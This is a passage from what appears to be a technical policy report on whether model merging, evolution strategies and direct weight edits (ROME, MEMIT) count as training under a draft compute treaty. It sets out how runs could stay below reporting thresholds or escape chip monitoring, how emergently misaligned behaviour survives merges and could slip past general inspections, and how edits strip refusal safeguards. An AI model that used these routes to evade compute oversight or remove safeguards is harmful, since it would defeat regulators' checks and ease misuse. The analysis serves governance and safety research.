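If A and B are the parents' updates (their task vectors), a weighted merge can only produce an update of the form αA + βB, where α and β are the proportions. All such mixtures together are called the span of A and B. Zhou and Rodolà measured how much of the joint oracle's update, J, lies within that span:

share captured = 1 − ‖J − (αA + βB)‖² / ‖J‖²

using the α and β that bring the mixture closest to J.

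Suppose a model has three weights. One parent's update is (1, 0, 0), the other's is (0, 1, 0), and joint training produces the update (2, 1, 3). Mixtures of the parents' updates can change the first two weights by any amount but never change the third. The closest mixture is (2, 1, 0), which captures (4 + 1) / (4 + 1 + 9), or about 36%, of the joint update, measured by squared length.

The actual figures were 37% for Qwen3-8B and 30% for Google's Gemma-2-9B. Allowing different proportions in each part of the network raised them only to 40% and 33%. Most of the joint update lay in directions that neither parent's training had taken. The parents' updates were nearly at right angles, so cancellation between them does not explain the low figures.

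TIES treats each weight separately, so its result can fall outside the span, but it did no better on the hidden-word test. A merge with separate proportions for every weight could match almost any model, but finding those billions of proportions would require data and would amount to training.

Models with quite different weights can have similar abilities, as the merge's good classification score shows, so the geometry alone does not prove that merging must fail. Zhou and Rodolà therefore tested the part of the joint update that lies outside the span. The original model with only this part added found no secret words. When they added it gradually to the closest mixture, accuracy rose almost in a straight line from 9.7% to 23.7%. This part is therefore necessary for this oracle's ability but useless without the rest of the update. Some other set of weights might produce the same ability,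 but none of the merges they tried came close.

The experiment tested only one ability of this sort, and only with low-rank adapters, which are compact and restrict how the weights can change. Merging fully fine-tuned models, especially large ones, might give different results. The 64-billion-parameter merge that beat joint training on new tasks combined fully fine-tuned models, but its gain was a general improvement and did not depend on one specialized ability.

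### Traits that parents share

In Zhou and Rodolà's second set of models, the parents already had an emergent trait. Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice or risky financial advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions too, an effect called emergent misalignment. When Zhou and Rodolà merged a medical model with a financial one, the result kept between 83% and 96% of this broad misalignment, whatever the proportions of the two.

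Broad misalignment largely disappeared when only one parent had it. An equal mixture of the medical model and a harmless one kept about 1% of it. It also faded faster than the behaviour the training had targeted. In one Qwen model, a merge with 40% of a harmless adapter kept 10% of the broad misalignment but 37% of the bad medical advice. Across four models and seven mixing proportions, the targeted behaviour persisted significantly more than the broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons, and significantly less in none.

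These results make the third claim doubtful for emergent abilities, but they also make inspections harder. An inspector who tested a merged model only with general questions might find nothing wrong, even though the model would still give dangerous medical advice. Merging two parents with the same hidden flaw would preserve it almost intact.

### Merging runs that each stay below a limit

By merging models from several permitted training runs, a developer can produce a model whose total training compute exceeds the limit for one run. Whether that model would be as capable as one from a single large run depends on how much the original models have in common and how the developer combines them.

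Merging more fine-tuned models soon brings little benefit. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, made 10,866 merged models from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned experts in nine fields, including algebra, physics and programming. The average error of a merge of k experts closely followed

error = floor + A / (k + b)

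where the floor and A depend on the size of the original model and b is a small correction. Larger models had a lower floor, and merging more experts brought the error closer to it. If b is zero, five experts remove 80% of the part of the error that merging can remove, and nine remove 89%. In practice, gains flattened at about five or six experts.

They attribute this to the way merging averages the experts' updates. Averaging more updates reduces random variation, as with repeated measurements, but the result settles at the average update instead of growing indefinitely. A merge of 100 small fine-tunes would therefore not resemble one run with 100 times the compute. The formula assumes the total strength of the updates stays the same as their number grows. A developer could instead add every task vector at full strength, but this risks more interference.

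Wang and colleagues say that merging approaches the performance of joint fine-tuning with negligible computing time. The computing time can be negligible only for the merging step, because somebody still has to train the expert models.

*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) split up pre-training. It first trained one model on mixed text, then trained eight copies of it, each on a different kind of text, such as court opinions or web pages. The total number of training steps was the same as in a single ordinary run. With 1.3 billion parameters, the single run reached a perplexity of 14.2 on the kinds of text used in training. An equal average of the eight copies did much worse, at 18.0. A weighted average reached 13.4, but its proportions changed with the kind of text being tested, so 13.4 is not the score of one general model.

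The copies also needed a substantial shared start. In the main experiments, half of the training steps came before the split. When Li and colleagues skipped this phase, averages of the copies had perplexities in the thousands, even though all the copies had started from the same random weights. This restricts evasion by a single merge. If the shared phase is the largest run, then

largest possible total = limit on one run / share of compute in the shared phase

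If half the compute goes into the shared phase, the total can be at most twice the limit. That split is realistic, because the shared run used 47% of the compute in the earlier example under the draft treaty, where ten task vectors were added to one pre-trained model.

Repeating the process could get around this restriction. Li and colleagues later trained 64 models in four rounds, starting each new model from a weighted average of earlier ones. A developer could continue for many rounds without any one run becoming large. The 64 models had about 350 million parameters each, and together they performed about as well as a single 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with roughly 2.5 times as much computing time. However, this result came from an ensemble, which runs the models side by side and combines their predictions. An ensemble changes no weights, so a weight-change test would not apply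 to it.

### Separate experts in one model

Joining separately trained parts works better than averaging them if the developer plans for it. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo* so that organizations could contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. They trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Each contributor then trained a new expert on 50 billion tokens of its own text, alongside a frozen copy of the public model. The researchers combined the experts into a single mixture-of-experts model, as TNG did with R1's experts, and briefly trained the router on public data.

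| Model | Average score on 24 tests |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Equal average of the separately trained models | 39.6 |
| Best single expert | 42.5 |
| Ensemble | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo with four experts | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same compute but half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, all the data and twice the compute | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo slightly outperformed joint training with the same compute, and achieved about three quarters of the improvement that joint training brought with twice the compute. The frozen copy was essential because every expert learned to work with it. Without it, the joined model averaged only 38.8. FlexOlmo is slower to run than the 7-billion-parameter public model because its full version uses 20 billion parameters for each token.

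*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) describes a related method that joins separately trained experts and then fine-tunes the whole model. Shi and colleagues tried a version that used only public data for the final stage, and it averaged 40.0. The original method needs a final joint training run on all the data, and a regulator could require the developer to report that run.

FlexOlmo shows how separate runs could each stay below the draft treaty's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. By the usual estimate, pre-training the public model took about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, so its developer would have to report it. Each expert took somewhat more than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so its contributor would not have to report anything. Together, the runs of this size for the full model used 400 billion tokens and at least 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, which would have to be reported if it were a single run.

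This is far below the scale of the largest models, and it is uncertain whether the method works as well at that scale. The experts fit together only because their developers agreed on the frozen copy and the router design beforehand. A regulator could reasonably treat runs that follow a shared plan like this as one project and apply the threshold to their total compute.

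## Evolutionary merging and evolution strategies: optimization without backpropagation

A program can find good merging proportions without calculating gradients. It builds a candidate model, tests it, and uses the score to decide what to try next. The company Sakana AI made its merge of Japanese and mathematics models this way, with the program setting only six numbers. Since 2025, researchers have used a similar approach to adjust each of a language model's billions of weights individually. Neither search uses backpropagation, so a definition of training based on gradient steps would exclude both. The draft treaty's phrase "search/learning methods" covers them, though that may be too broad.

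### Mixing weights and reordering layers

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, searched two kinds of recipe. One kind mixes the parents' weights, using TIES and DARE to reduce interference. Two numbers for each parent set how strongly to add its changes and what share of them to keep. The method can also use separate numbers for each layer, which would require about 200 numbers for three 32-layer parents, counting their input and output tables.

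The other kind keeps the weights unchanged but changes the order in which tokens pass through the layers. A token might go through most of one model, then a few layers of another, then back to the first. With two 32-layer models and 60 steps, there are about 10¹⁰⁹ possible routes. To make the search manageable, Akiba and colleagues listed all 64 layers in order three times, and the program selected which of the 192 entries to use. Because layers can work badly with inputs unlike those they were trained on, the program also set scaling factors for jumps from one layer to another, up to 4,096 in all.

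Both searches used CMA-ES, a standard algorithm for problems without usable gradients. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw a group of recipes at random around a central guess.
2. Build the model for each recipe and score it on sample problems.
3. Move the centre towards the recipes that scored best, and reshape the spread so that the next group contains more like them.

The mixing search tried recipes in groups of 4 + 3 ln n, rounded down, where n is how many numbers the program has to set, so six numbers give groups of nine. It tried 1,000 recipes and kept the best. The layer-order search ran for 100 rounds with 128 candidates in each.

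### A mathematics model that works in Japanese

The parents were Shisa Gamma, a Japanese model, and two English mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel. All three derive from Mistral 7B. To score candidate merges, Akiba and colleagues translated 1,069 school mathematics problems into Japanese. They kept 250 other problems from the same collection for the final test. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

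| Model | Japanese mathematics | General Japanese tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4% | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| Merge with standard settings | 35.2% | 66.3 |
| Merge with searched mixing | 52.0% | 70.5 |
| Merge with searched layer order | 36.4% | 53.2 |
| Merge with both searches | 55.2% | 66.2 |
| Best fine-tuned parent | 43.2% | 55.9 |

The same merging method scored 35.2% with standard settings, and using the search to choose six numbers raised this to 52.0%. More complicated recipes brought no notable improvement, which Akiba and colleagues attribute to the small set of scoring problems. The merged model also beat the best result from fine-tuning a parent model on the same 1,069 problems, and it kept its general Japanese ability, which fine-tuning usually damaged.

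The merge made an existing mathematical skill usable in Japanese. Abel already solved 30% of the Japanese problems, and WizardMath solves 83.2% of such problems in English. Song and Zheng's description of the result as "a capability present in neither parent model individually" is therefore too strong. Akiba and colleagues looked at why a similar merge of larger models succeeded where its mathematics parent had failed. In some cases the parent had reasoned correctly but answered in English, and in others it had misunderstood the Japanese.

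### Later merge searches

Sakana AI's web page *Evolutionary Model Merge* (2024, since updated) says that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the research in January 2025. Two widely used open-source tools, mergekit and Optuna Hub, now include the method. *Model Merging* notes that scoring the candidates takes more computing power than most hobbyists have, and describes a version called MERGE³ that needs less. When MERGE³ was used to merge a mathematics model with models for three languages, accuracy in each language was 10–20% higher than with standard merging. *EvoGM* (2026) replaces some of the random trial and error with a program that learns which proportions to propose, and uses the best merged models as parents for the next round.

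A search adds less when the parent models already have the same skill. In *Darwin Family*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) used 14 numbers to merge two related models with 27 billion parameters. The merged model scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question test of graduate-level science. Its better parent scored about 86%, a difference of less than two questions.

A later Sakana AI method puts no fixed limit on how many numbers the search sets. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) keep a collection of models and repeatedly merge two of them. For each merge, the program picks a mixing ratio and a point in the list of weights, then uses the ratio before that point and the reverse ratio after it. If the merged model scores better than the worst model in the collection, it replaces that model and can be merged again. After many merges, a model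 can have many sections that combine the original models in different proportions.

The researchers tested this by merging WizardMath, which scored 74% on school mathematics and zero on a web-shopping task, with AgentEvol, which scored 6% and 89% respectively. CMA-ES, with one mixing proportion for each of 32 layers, produced a merge with an average score of 49.1%. The new method's merge averaged 63.5%. It scored 87% on shopping, close to AgentEvol's 89%, but only 40% on mathematics.

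They also used their method to make a classifier of handwritten digits, with 19,210 weights, from networks with entirely random weights. The program merged networks and added random noise to the results. The final classifier did about as well as one made by running CMA-ES directly on all the weights. Because the starting networks had no useful abilities, this was training from scratch with merging as one of the operations, but a rule that exempted merging by name would still exempt it.

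Abrantes and colleagues left out the random noise when they merged language models, because random changes tend not to work well on large models. A month later, another group showed that such changes can work if the program averages them instead of keeping only the best.

### One step of an evolution strategy

An evolution strategy starts from one model and makes N copies, each with different random noise added to its weights. It scores every copy and then moves the original weights according to

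new weights = old weights + α × (1/N) × Σ zₙεₙ

Here εₙ is the random perturbation for copy n, drawn from a bell curve separately for each weight. The copy has weights equal to the old weights plus σεₙ, so σ controls the amount of noise. The number α sets the size of the step. The normalized score, zₙ, is

zₙ = (score of copy n − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

so copies that did better than average count positively and the others negatively.

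Suppose a model has two weights, (1.0, 2.0), and the ideal values are (1.6, 2.5). The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared distances from those values, so the starting score is 0.39. The program receives only scores, not the ideal values. With σ = 0.1, it tries three perturbations.

| Perturbation | Weights of the copy | Score | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (1.10, 2.05) | 0.55 | 1.41 |
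| (−1, 0.5) | (0.90, 2.05) | 0.31 | −0.59 |
| (0, −1) | (1.00, 1.90) | 0.28 | −0.82 |

The average of the perturbations, weighted by their normalized scores, has a first component of (1.41 + 0.59 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 and a second of (0.705 − 0.295 + 0.82) / 3 = 0.41. With α = 0.3, the new weights are (1.20, 2.12), and the score rises to 0.70, which is higher than the score of any of the three copies. The low-scoring copies also helped, because the step moves away from them.

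Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Merging to Evolution* that the evolution strategies update rule produces a weighted merge when the parents' task vectors replace the random perturbations. They merge ten fine-tuned versions of a small Google model this way, then continue from the merged model with random perturbations.

### Why this follows a gradient

Many useful scores have no usable gradient. Suppose a model solves a problem only if a certain weight is above 1.5, and the weight is now 1.4. A tiny change to the weight doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero. But if the program makes many copies of the model and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weight in each, about 16% of the copies solve the problem. If the starting weight were 1.45, about 31% would. The average score over noisy copies therefore rises smoothly with the starting weight,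 even though the score of any single model jumps from 0 to 1.

This average is the smoothed score. Its gradient is

average of [score(weights + σε) × ε] / σ

and an evolution strategy estimates this average from N samples. The formula is easiest to understand where the score changes almost linearly:

score(weights + σε) ≈ score(weights) + σ × (g · ε)

where g is the ordinary gradient. Multiply both sides by ε and average over many perturbations. The first term disappears because the perturbations average to zero, and the second becomes σg. Dividing by σ leaves g. Normalizing the scores mainly changes the length of the step.

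*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proved more generally that the expected update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows, provided the noise shrinks quickly enough and some fairly mild conditions hold. An evolution strategy therefore estimates by trial and error the direction that backpropagation would calculate. This is learning by any functional definition, although users of the method call it "gradient-free" because it finds the direction without backpropagation.

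The estimate is very noisy. With 30 perturbations and 7 billion weights, a rough calculation suggests that at most about 1/15,000 of a step's length points along the gradient. The rest is random movement, most of which has little effect on the score. This would explain why evolution strategies move the weights further than reinforcement learning does and change more of them, a finding that *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites from earlier research. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also reports similar accuracy from different changes to the weights. As with the DeepSeek mixtures, the size of a change to the weights does not reliably indicate its effect.

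### Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Researchers had long assumed that it could not handle billions of weights. The team used 30 perturbations per step, while earlier versions used 10,000 or more on networks with only millions of weights. The task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared the results with two common forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, and gave every method the same number of practice attempts.

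| Model | Original | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The evolution strategy outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models tested, even though it used the same settings for every model and the reinforcement learning settings were tuned separately for each one.

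Others have not reproduced a lead this large. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) used Qiu and colleagues' software on two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. GRPO did slightly better, scoring 80.4% on school mathematics in one comparison, against 77.4% for evolution strategies. The paper suggests that differences in the GRPO software, settings or tests may explain the conflicting results. It also reports catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model had before. Even in these less favourable results, evolution strategies came within a few points of GRPO, a leading training method.

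Evolution strategies can also teach behaviour that is awkward to train with gradients. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. The model earned one point for a correct answer and one for assessing its own knowledge correctly. Backpropagation cannot carry a gradient across two separate conversations, but an evolution strategy needs only the total score. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate ability, the self-knowledge of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.29 to 1.02. OpenAI's GPT 5.2, without this training, scored 0.94. The improvement came mainly from a small share of the weight changes, which fits the idea that most of the changes are irrelevant.

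### Coverage and the choice of test

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to models with up to 32 billion parameters. It measured how often at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

Reinforcement learning tended to make the first answer more reliable but reduce the variety of answers. Evolution strategies usually matched it at two attempts and did better with more. On school mathematics, some of the original Qwen models outperformed their reinforcement-learning versions when given enough attempts, but none outperformed their evolution-strategy versions. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* also finds that evolution strategies give broader coverage than GRPO.

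Hayes and colleagues counted the problems that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model gained and lost through each kind of training.

| Test | Gained, evolution strategy | Gained, reinforcement learning | Lost, evolution strategy | Lost, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Olympiad Bench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

These figures cover only mathematics, the subject of the training, so they do not refute the evidence of forgetting. The comparison is also less controlled than it looks, because the reinforcement-learning model in the table came from another group, and Hayes and several colleagues had helped develop the evolution strategy they were testing.

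The results are another problem for the capability reading. Reinforcement learning clearly adds capability when an inspector scores one answer per problem, but it can appear to remove some when the inspector allows 128 attempts. Under the second test, a full training run might not count as training.

### Pre-training without a backward pass

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already knows a lot. Sarkar and colleagues wanted to know whether an evolution strategy could also train a language model from random weights, which needs far more perturbations. Running that many is slow because AI chips are efficient when many inputs share the same weights, but in an ordinary evolution strategy each perturbed copy of the model has different weights.

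Their method, EGGROLL, builds each perturbation from two thin tables of random numbers, A and B. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full perturbation needs about 16.8 million random numbers. The simplest thin version needs 8,192. If x is the input and W the layer's weights, the output of a perturbed copy is

xWᵀ + σ(xB)Aᵀ

All the copies share the large multiplication, xWᵀ, and only the small second part differs. EGGROLL runs at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary inference. Each perturbation is simple, but a sum of thousands of them can change a layer in any direction, so the method does not restrict what the model can learn.

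To test pre-training, Sarkar and colleagues built a small six-layer recurrent network that stores every weight as an 8-bit integer. It learned to predict text one character at a time. With 1,048,576 perturbations per step, its error was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step.

This shows that pre-training without gradients is possible, but not that it is practical for large models. The two networks had different designs, and the transformer used plain gradient descent, which usually works poorly for transformers. The evolution strategy learned more from the same text but needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours, which a developer short of data might sometimes accept.

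The method is much closer to practical use in fine-tuning. After 12 hours on 32 GPUs, it raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 7% to 33%.

### Counting the forward passes

An evolution strategy spends nearly all its compute running the perturbed copies forwards, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps. At each step, 30 copies answer 200 problems, using 500 tokens per problem. The total is

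2 × 7 billion × (1,000 × 30 × 200 × 500) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Adding the noise and updating the weights takes comparatively little compute. Under a rule that counted only backpropagation, the whole run would count as zero compute. Reinforcement learning takes about 10 FLOP per parameter per token, five times as much as evolution strategies. In practice the totals may be closer, because the two methods need different numbers of attempts. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* describes the two methods' compute requirements as comparable.

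The same accounting applies to merge searches. In Sakana AI's mixing search, each of 1,000 candidates answered the 1,069 scoring problems, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Fine-tuning went through those problems three times, at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If the texts were about equally long, the search took 1,000 × 2 / (3 × 6), or roughly 110 times as much compute as one full fine-tuning run. At 500 tokens per problem, the search took about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the draft treaty's reporting threshold.

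Counting forward passes matters most for pre-training. If evolution strategies still needed 180 times as much compute at larger scales, a run that takes 10²² FLOP with backpropagation would take about 1.8 × 10²⁴ with an evolution strategy, above the draft treaty's threshold for a general ban. Because the treaty counts all operations, its limits would restrict such a run more tightly than one that uses backpropagation, while a limit on backpropagation alone would not restrict it.

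Monitoring the chips may not reveal the run either, because most of the work is inference. The machines also need to exchange very little data. In ordinary training spread over many machines, each machine may have to share a full gradient at every step, which is 14 gigabytes for 7 billion weights at 16 bits. Machines running an evolution strategy can recreate each other's noise from random seeds, so they need to exchange only the scores, and thirty scores fit in 120 bytes. Qiu and colleagues suggest spreading such a run over several data centres.

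Comparing hashes of the weights would reveal the run, because the weights change after every step. Counting any change to the weights as training would therefore include real training that a definition based on gradient steps would miss.

### Where "optimizes parameters" should begin

The searches differ enormously in how many numbers they set.

| Search | Numbers to set | Source of the possible changes |
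|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues, mixing | 6 | Task vectors of three parents |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 | Task vectors of two parents |
| CMA-ES merge tested by Abrantes and colleagues | 32 | Weights of two parents |
| Akiba and colleagues, layer order | 192 choices and up to 4,096 scaling factors | Parents' layers |
| Abrantes and colleagues, digit classifier | 19,210 | Random networks and random noise |
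| Qiu and colleagues | 0.5 to 8 billion | Random noise |
| Sarkar and colleagues, fine-tuning | Up to 14 billion | Random noise |

Read literally, the draft treaty's definition covers everything in the table, except possibly the order of layers, which a developer could argue is not a parameter. This argument would rarely help in practice, because the layer search depends on its scaling factors, which are new parameters. When Akiba and colleagues tried a combined search on 13-billion-parameter models, it raised the score of the mixed model they started from from 31.2% to 34.0% with the scaling factors, but lowered it to 26.4% without them.

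Narrowing the definition with a minimum, such as 1,000 searched numbers, would exclude the six-number search, even though it improved performance in Japanese mathematics far more than the layer-order search, which set hundreds or thousands. Fine-tuning can also involve very few numbers. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* describes ESSA, a method that improves mathematical reasoning by searching only a compact summary of an adapter.

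The last column of the table is a better guide. A merge search can only recombine what its parent models learned in earlier training runs, whose compute a regulator can count. Random noise can move the weights in any direction, including directions that Zhou and Rodolà found no mixture of their two parent models could reach. By this measure, Wang and colleagues' procedure is merging until it first adds random noise, and training after that. They then score only 100 perturbed copies of a model with about 2 billion parameters, which takes too little compute for any plausible threshold to mark the transition.

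The purpose of the search also matters. Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to repair a 7-billion-parameter model after rounding it to 8 bits, by rewarding outputs that matched the original's. As with GPTQ, the unrounded parent already has a perfect score on that objective, so the repair is compression even though it uses random noise. "Optimizes parameters" should therefore start to apply when the search uses scores to move the weights in directions that no declared parent supplied, towards a goal that the parent has not already reached.

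An inspector could check a merge search by rebuilding the child from its parents and the recipe, but the rule would have to limit what a recipe can contain. An evolution strategy can have a short recipe too. Anyone with the original model, the random seeds and the normalized scores can repeat every update, apart from small rounding differences. A run of 1,000 steps with 30 perturbations each needs 30,000 seeds and 30,000 scores, about 240 kilobytes in total. If a rule exempted every model that an inspector could rebuild from a public parent and a small file, it would exempt this run. A merge recipe should contain only the method, the proportions and any seeds that, like DARE's, only select among the parents' own changes.

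Under this boundary, Sakana AI's merge does not count as a training run, although the merged model scored 22 points higher in Japanese mathematics than its best parent model. A regulator who adopted this boundary would still need to test the merged model itself.

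## Edits that remove a model's safeguards without training

Some important changes to a model don't require testing candidates, as a merge search does. Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and research since 2024 has shown that a small direct edit of the weights can largely remove these refusals. Such an edit adds little or no knowledge or skill and takes almost no compute, but it makes misuse easier. Earlier research on editing facts in models shows how a few seconds of arithmetic can have such a specific effect.

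### Changing one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) shows how to make a language model place the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris. The method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes one table of weights, W, in one layer. Meng and colleagues treat the table as a memory. It receives a key, k, a list of numbers representing the subject, and returns a value, Wk, which represents what the model associates with that subject.

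1. Find the key. The software runs the model on short texts that end with "Space Needle" and averages the numbers that reach the table.
2. Find the new value, v. The software searches for an output that would lead the model to answer "Paris", using at most 20 gradient steps. These steps adjust an activation, the table's output, while every weight stays fixed.
3. Change the table with a formula:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

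The matrix C records how the table's inputs vary together in Wikipedia text, much like H in GPTQ. It steers the change away from common inputs, which protects other facts.

Suppose a table has two inputs and two outputs, with weights (2, 0) for the first output and (0, 1) for the second. The key for the Space Needle is (1, 1), so its output is (2, 1), and the output that means Paris is (4, 0). If the inputs vary equally in every direction, C has no effect, and the formula changes the weights to (3, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5). The key (1, 1) now gives (4, 0). A landmark with the key (1, −1) still gives (2, −1). But the output for a landmark with the key (1, 0) changes half as much as the Space Needle's, so an edit can also disturb facts about similar subjects.

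All four weights changed, but the changes, (1, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5), are both multiples of the key. Such a change has rank one, which means that two short lists of numbers describe it completely. In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, ROME changes a table of about 10 million weights, but 8,000 numbers are enough to specify the edit.

### From one edit to ten thousand

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to many facts at once. The extended method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers (six in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J). It also begins with gradient steps on activations, then calculates the new weights with a formula.

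Both papers tested edits that insert false statements. The table shows how often the model assigned a higher probability to the false statement than to the true one, first in the original wording and then in other wordings. The last column shows how often it still assigned a higher probability to the true statement when the subject was a similar one.

| Model and method | Facts edited | New statement | Reworded | Similar subjects |
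|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | – | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning of one layer | 1 | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 1 | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | – | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 10,000 | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME edited single facts more precisely than fine-tuning did. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to treat the physicist Pierre Curie as a medical researcher, the model described Curie as the inventor of a vaccine but did not describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a doctor. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, GPT-J did no better than a coin toss on any of the three measures, while MEMIT still worked well.

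MEMIT can also add true information. Inserting 10,000 real facts raised GPT-J's accuracy on questions about them from 26.4% to 96.7%, which might count as training under the capability reading. But the method stores only simple associations, and only in one direction, so adding the fact of who runs a company does not by itself let the model answer which company that person runs. Meng and colleagues say that it does not cover mathematical or procedural knowledge. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) also applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time and found that the model's recall of other facts steadily deteriorated. Direct editing is therefore an unlikely way to build a much more capable model in secret.

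A definition based on gradient steps would probably exclude both methods, because neither applies its gradients to the weights. But the edit counts as training by the test that separates compression from fine-tuning, because the original GPT-2 XL puts the Space Needle in Seattle and so scores badly on an objective that rewards "Paris".

These edits involve very little training, however. One ROME edit takes about two seconds on one A6000 chip. Even at the chip's peak speed, that is around 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or about one 30-millionth of the draft treaty's reporting threshold. Inserting 10,000 facts with MEMIT took 7.4 hours, which by the same calculation is less than a two-thousandth of the threshold.

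### How common models without safeguards are

Removing a safeguard requires even less new information than changing a fact, because a model that refuses to explain something often already contains the answer. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 public models modified to weaken their safeguards. The modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion.

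Two studies counted such models on Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced family relationships between models and datasets, and covers models published up to March 2025. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026.

| How the model came about | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 3,471 together with direct edits |
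| Direct edit | 548 | Included above |
| Merging | 744 | 547 |
| Compression of an existing model | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Total | 11,598 | 12,182 |

Both totals are approximate. The first includes models that never had safeguards, such as the original Mistral 7B, which accounts for about 20 million downloads. For the second, an AI model sorted the records and nobody checked its accuracy. Both studies still find that most of these models are compressed copies.

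When a compressed or merged model lacks safeguards, the models it was made from usually lacked them too. In samples that Lin and colleagues tested, compressed models answered 68% of harmful prompts, compared with 72% for the models they came from. Merged models answered 66%, compared with 62% for their parents. By contrast, fine-tuning and direct edits made models that had usually refused harmful prompts comply with most of them.

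NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported at the end of May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 directly edited models, up from about 600 in 2024. The 6,000 figure probably includes compressed copies, since it is well above the number of originals 10a Labs had found by March. The number of new originals made by any method rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after software that automates the work appeared in late 2025.

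### How merging spreads or repairs unsafe behaviour

A merged model can also inherit unsafe behaviour from a parent model that nobody deliberately made unsafe. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that these methods transfer misalignment as well as expertise.

Other evidence suggests the damage is often partial. In one merge that Lin and colleagues examined, the parent models answered 85% and 47% of harmful prompts, and the merged model answered 58%. Zhou and Rodolà's merges with a harmless model likewise kept only part of the harmful behaviour. An unsafe parent is therefore a good reason to test a merged model, but it does not determine how safe the merged model will be.

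Hammoud and colleagues propose generating examples of safe behaviour and using them, along with examples from each parent model's speciality, to optimize the merge, so that safety is treated as another skill for the merged model to keep. Under the optimization reading, this safer merge would be a training run, but a merge with fixed proportions that ignored safety would not. A rule that placed burdens only on training runs would therefore discourage developers from making their merges safe.

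Merging arithmetic can also repair safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens them by accident, even when the data is harmless. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model, to follow instructions in three languages, write code and solve mathematics problems. They then added a task vector that represents safe behaviour:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + 0.5 × safety vector

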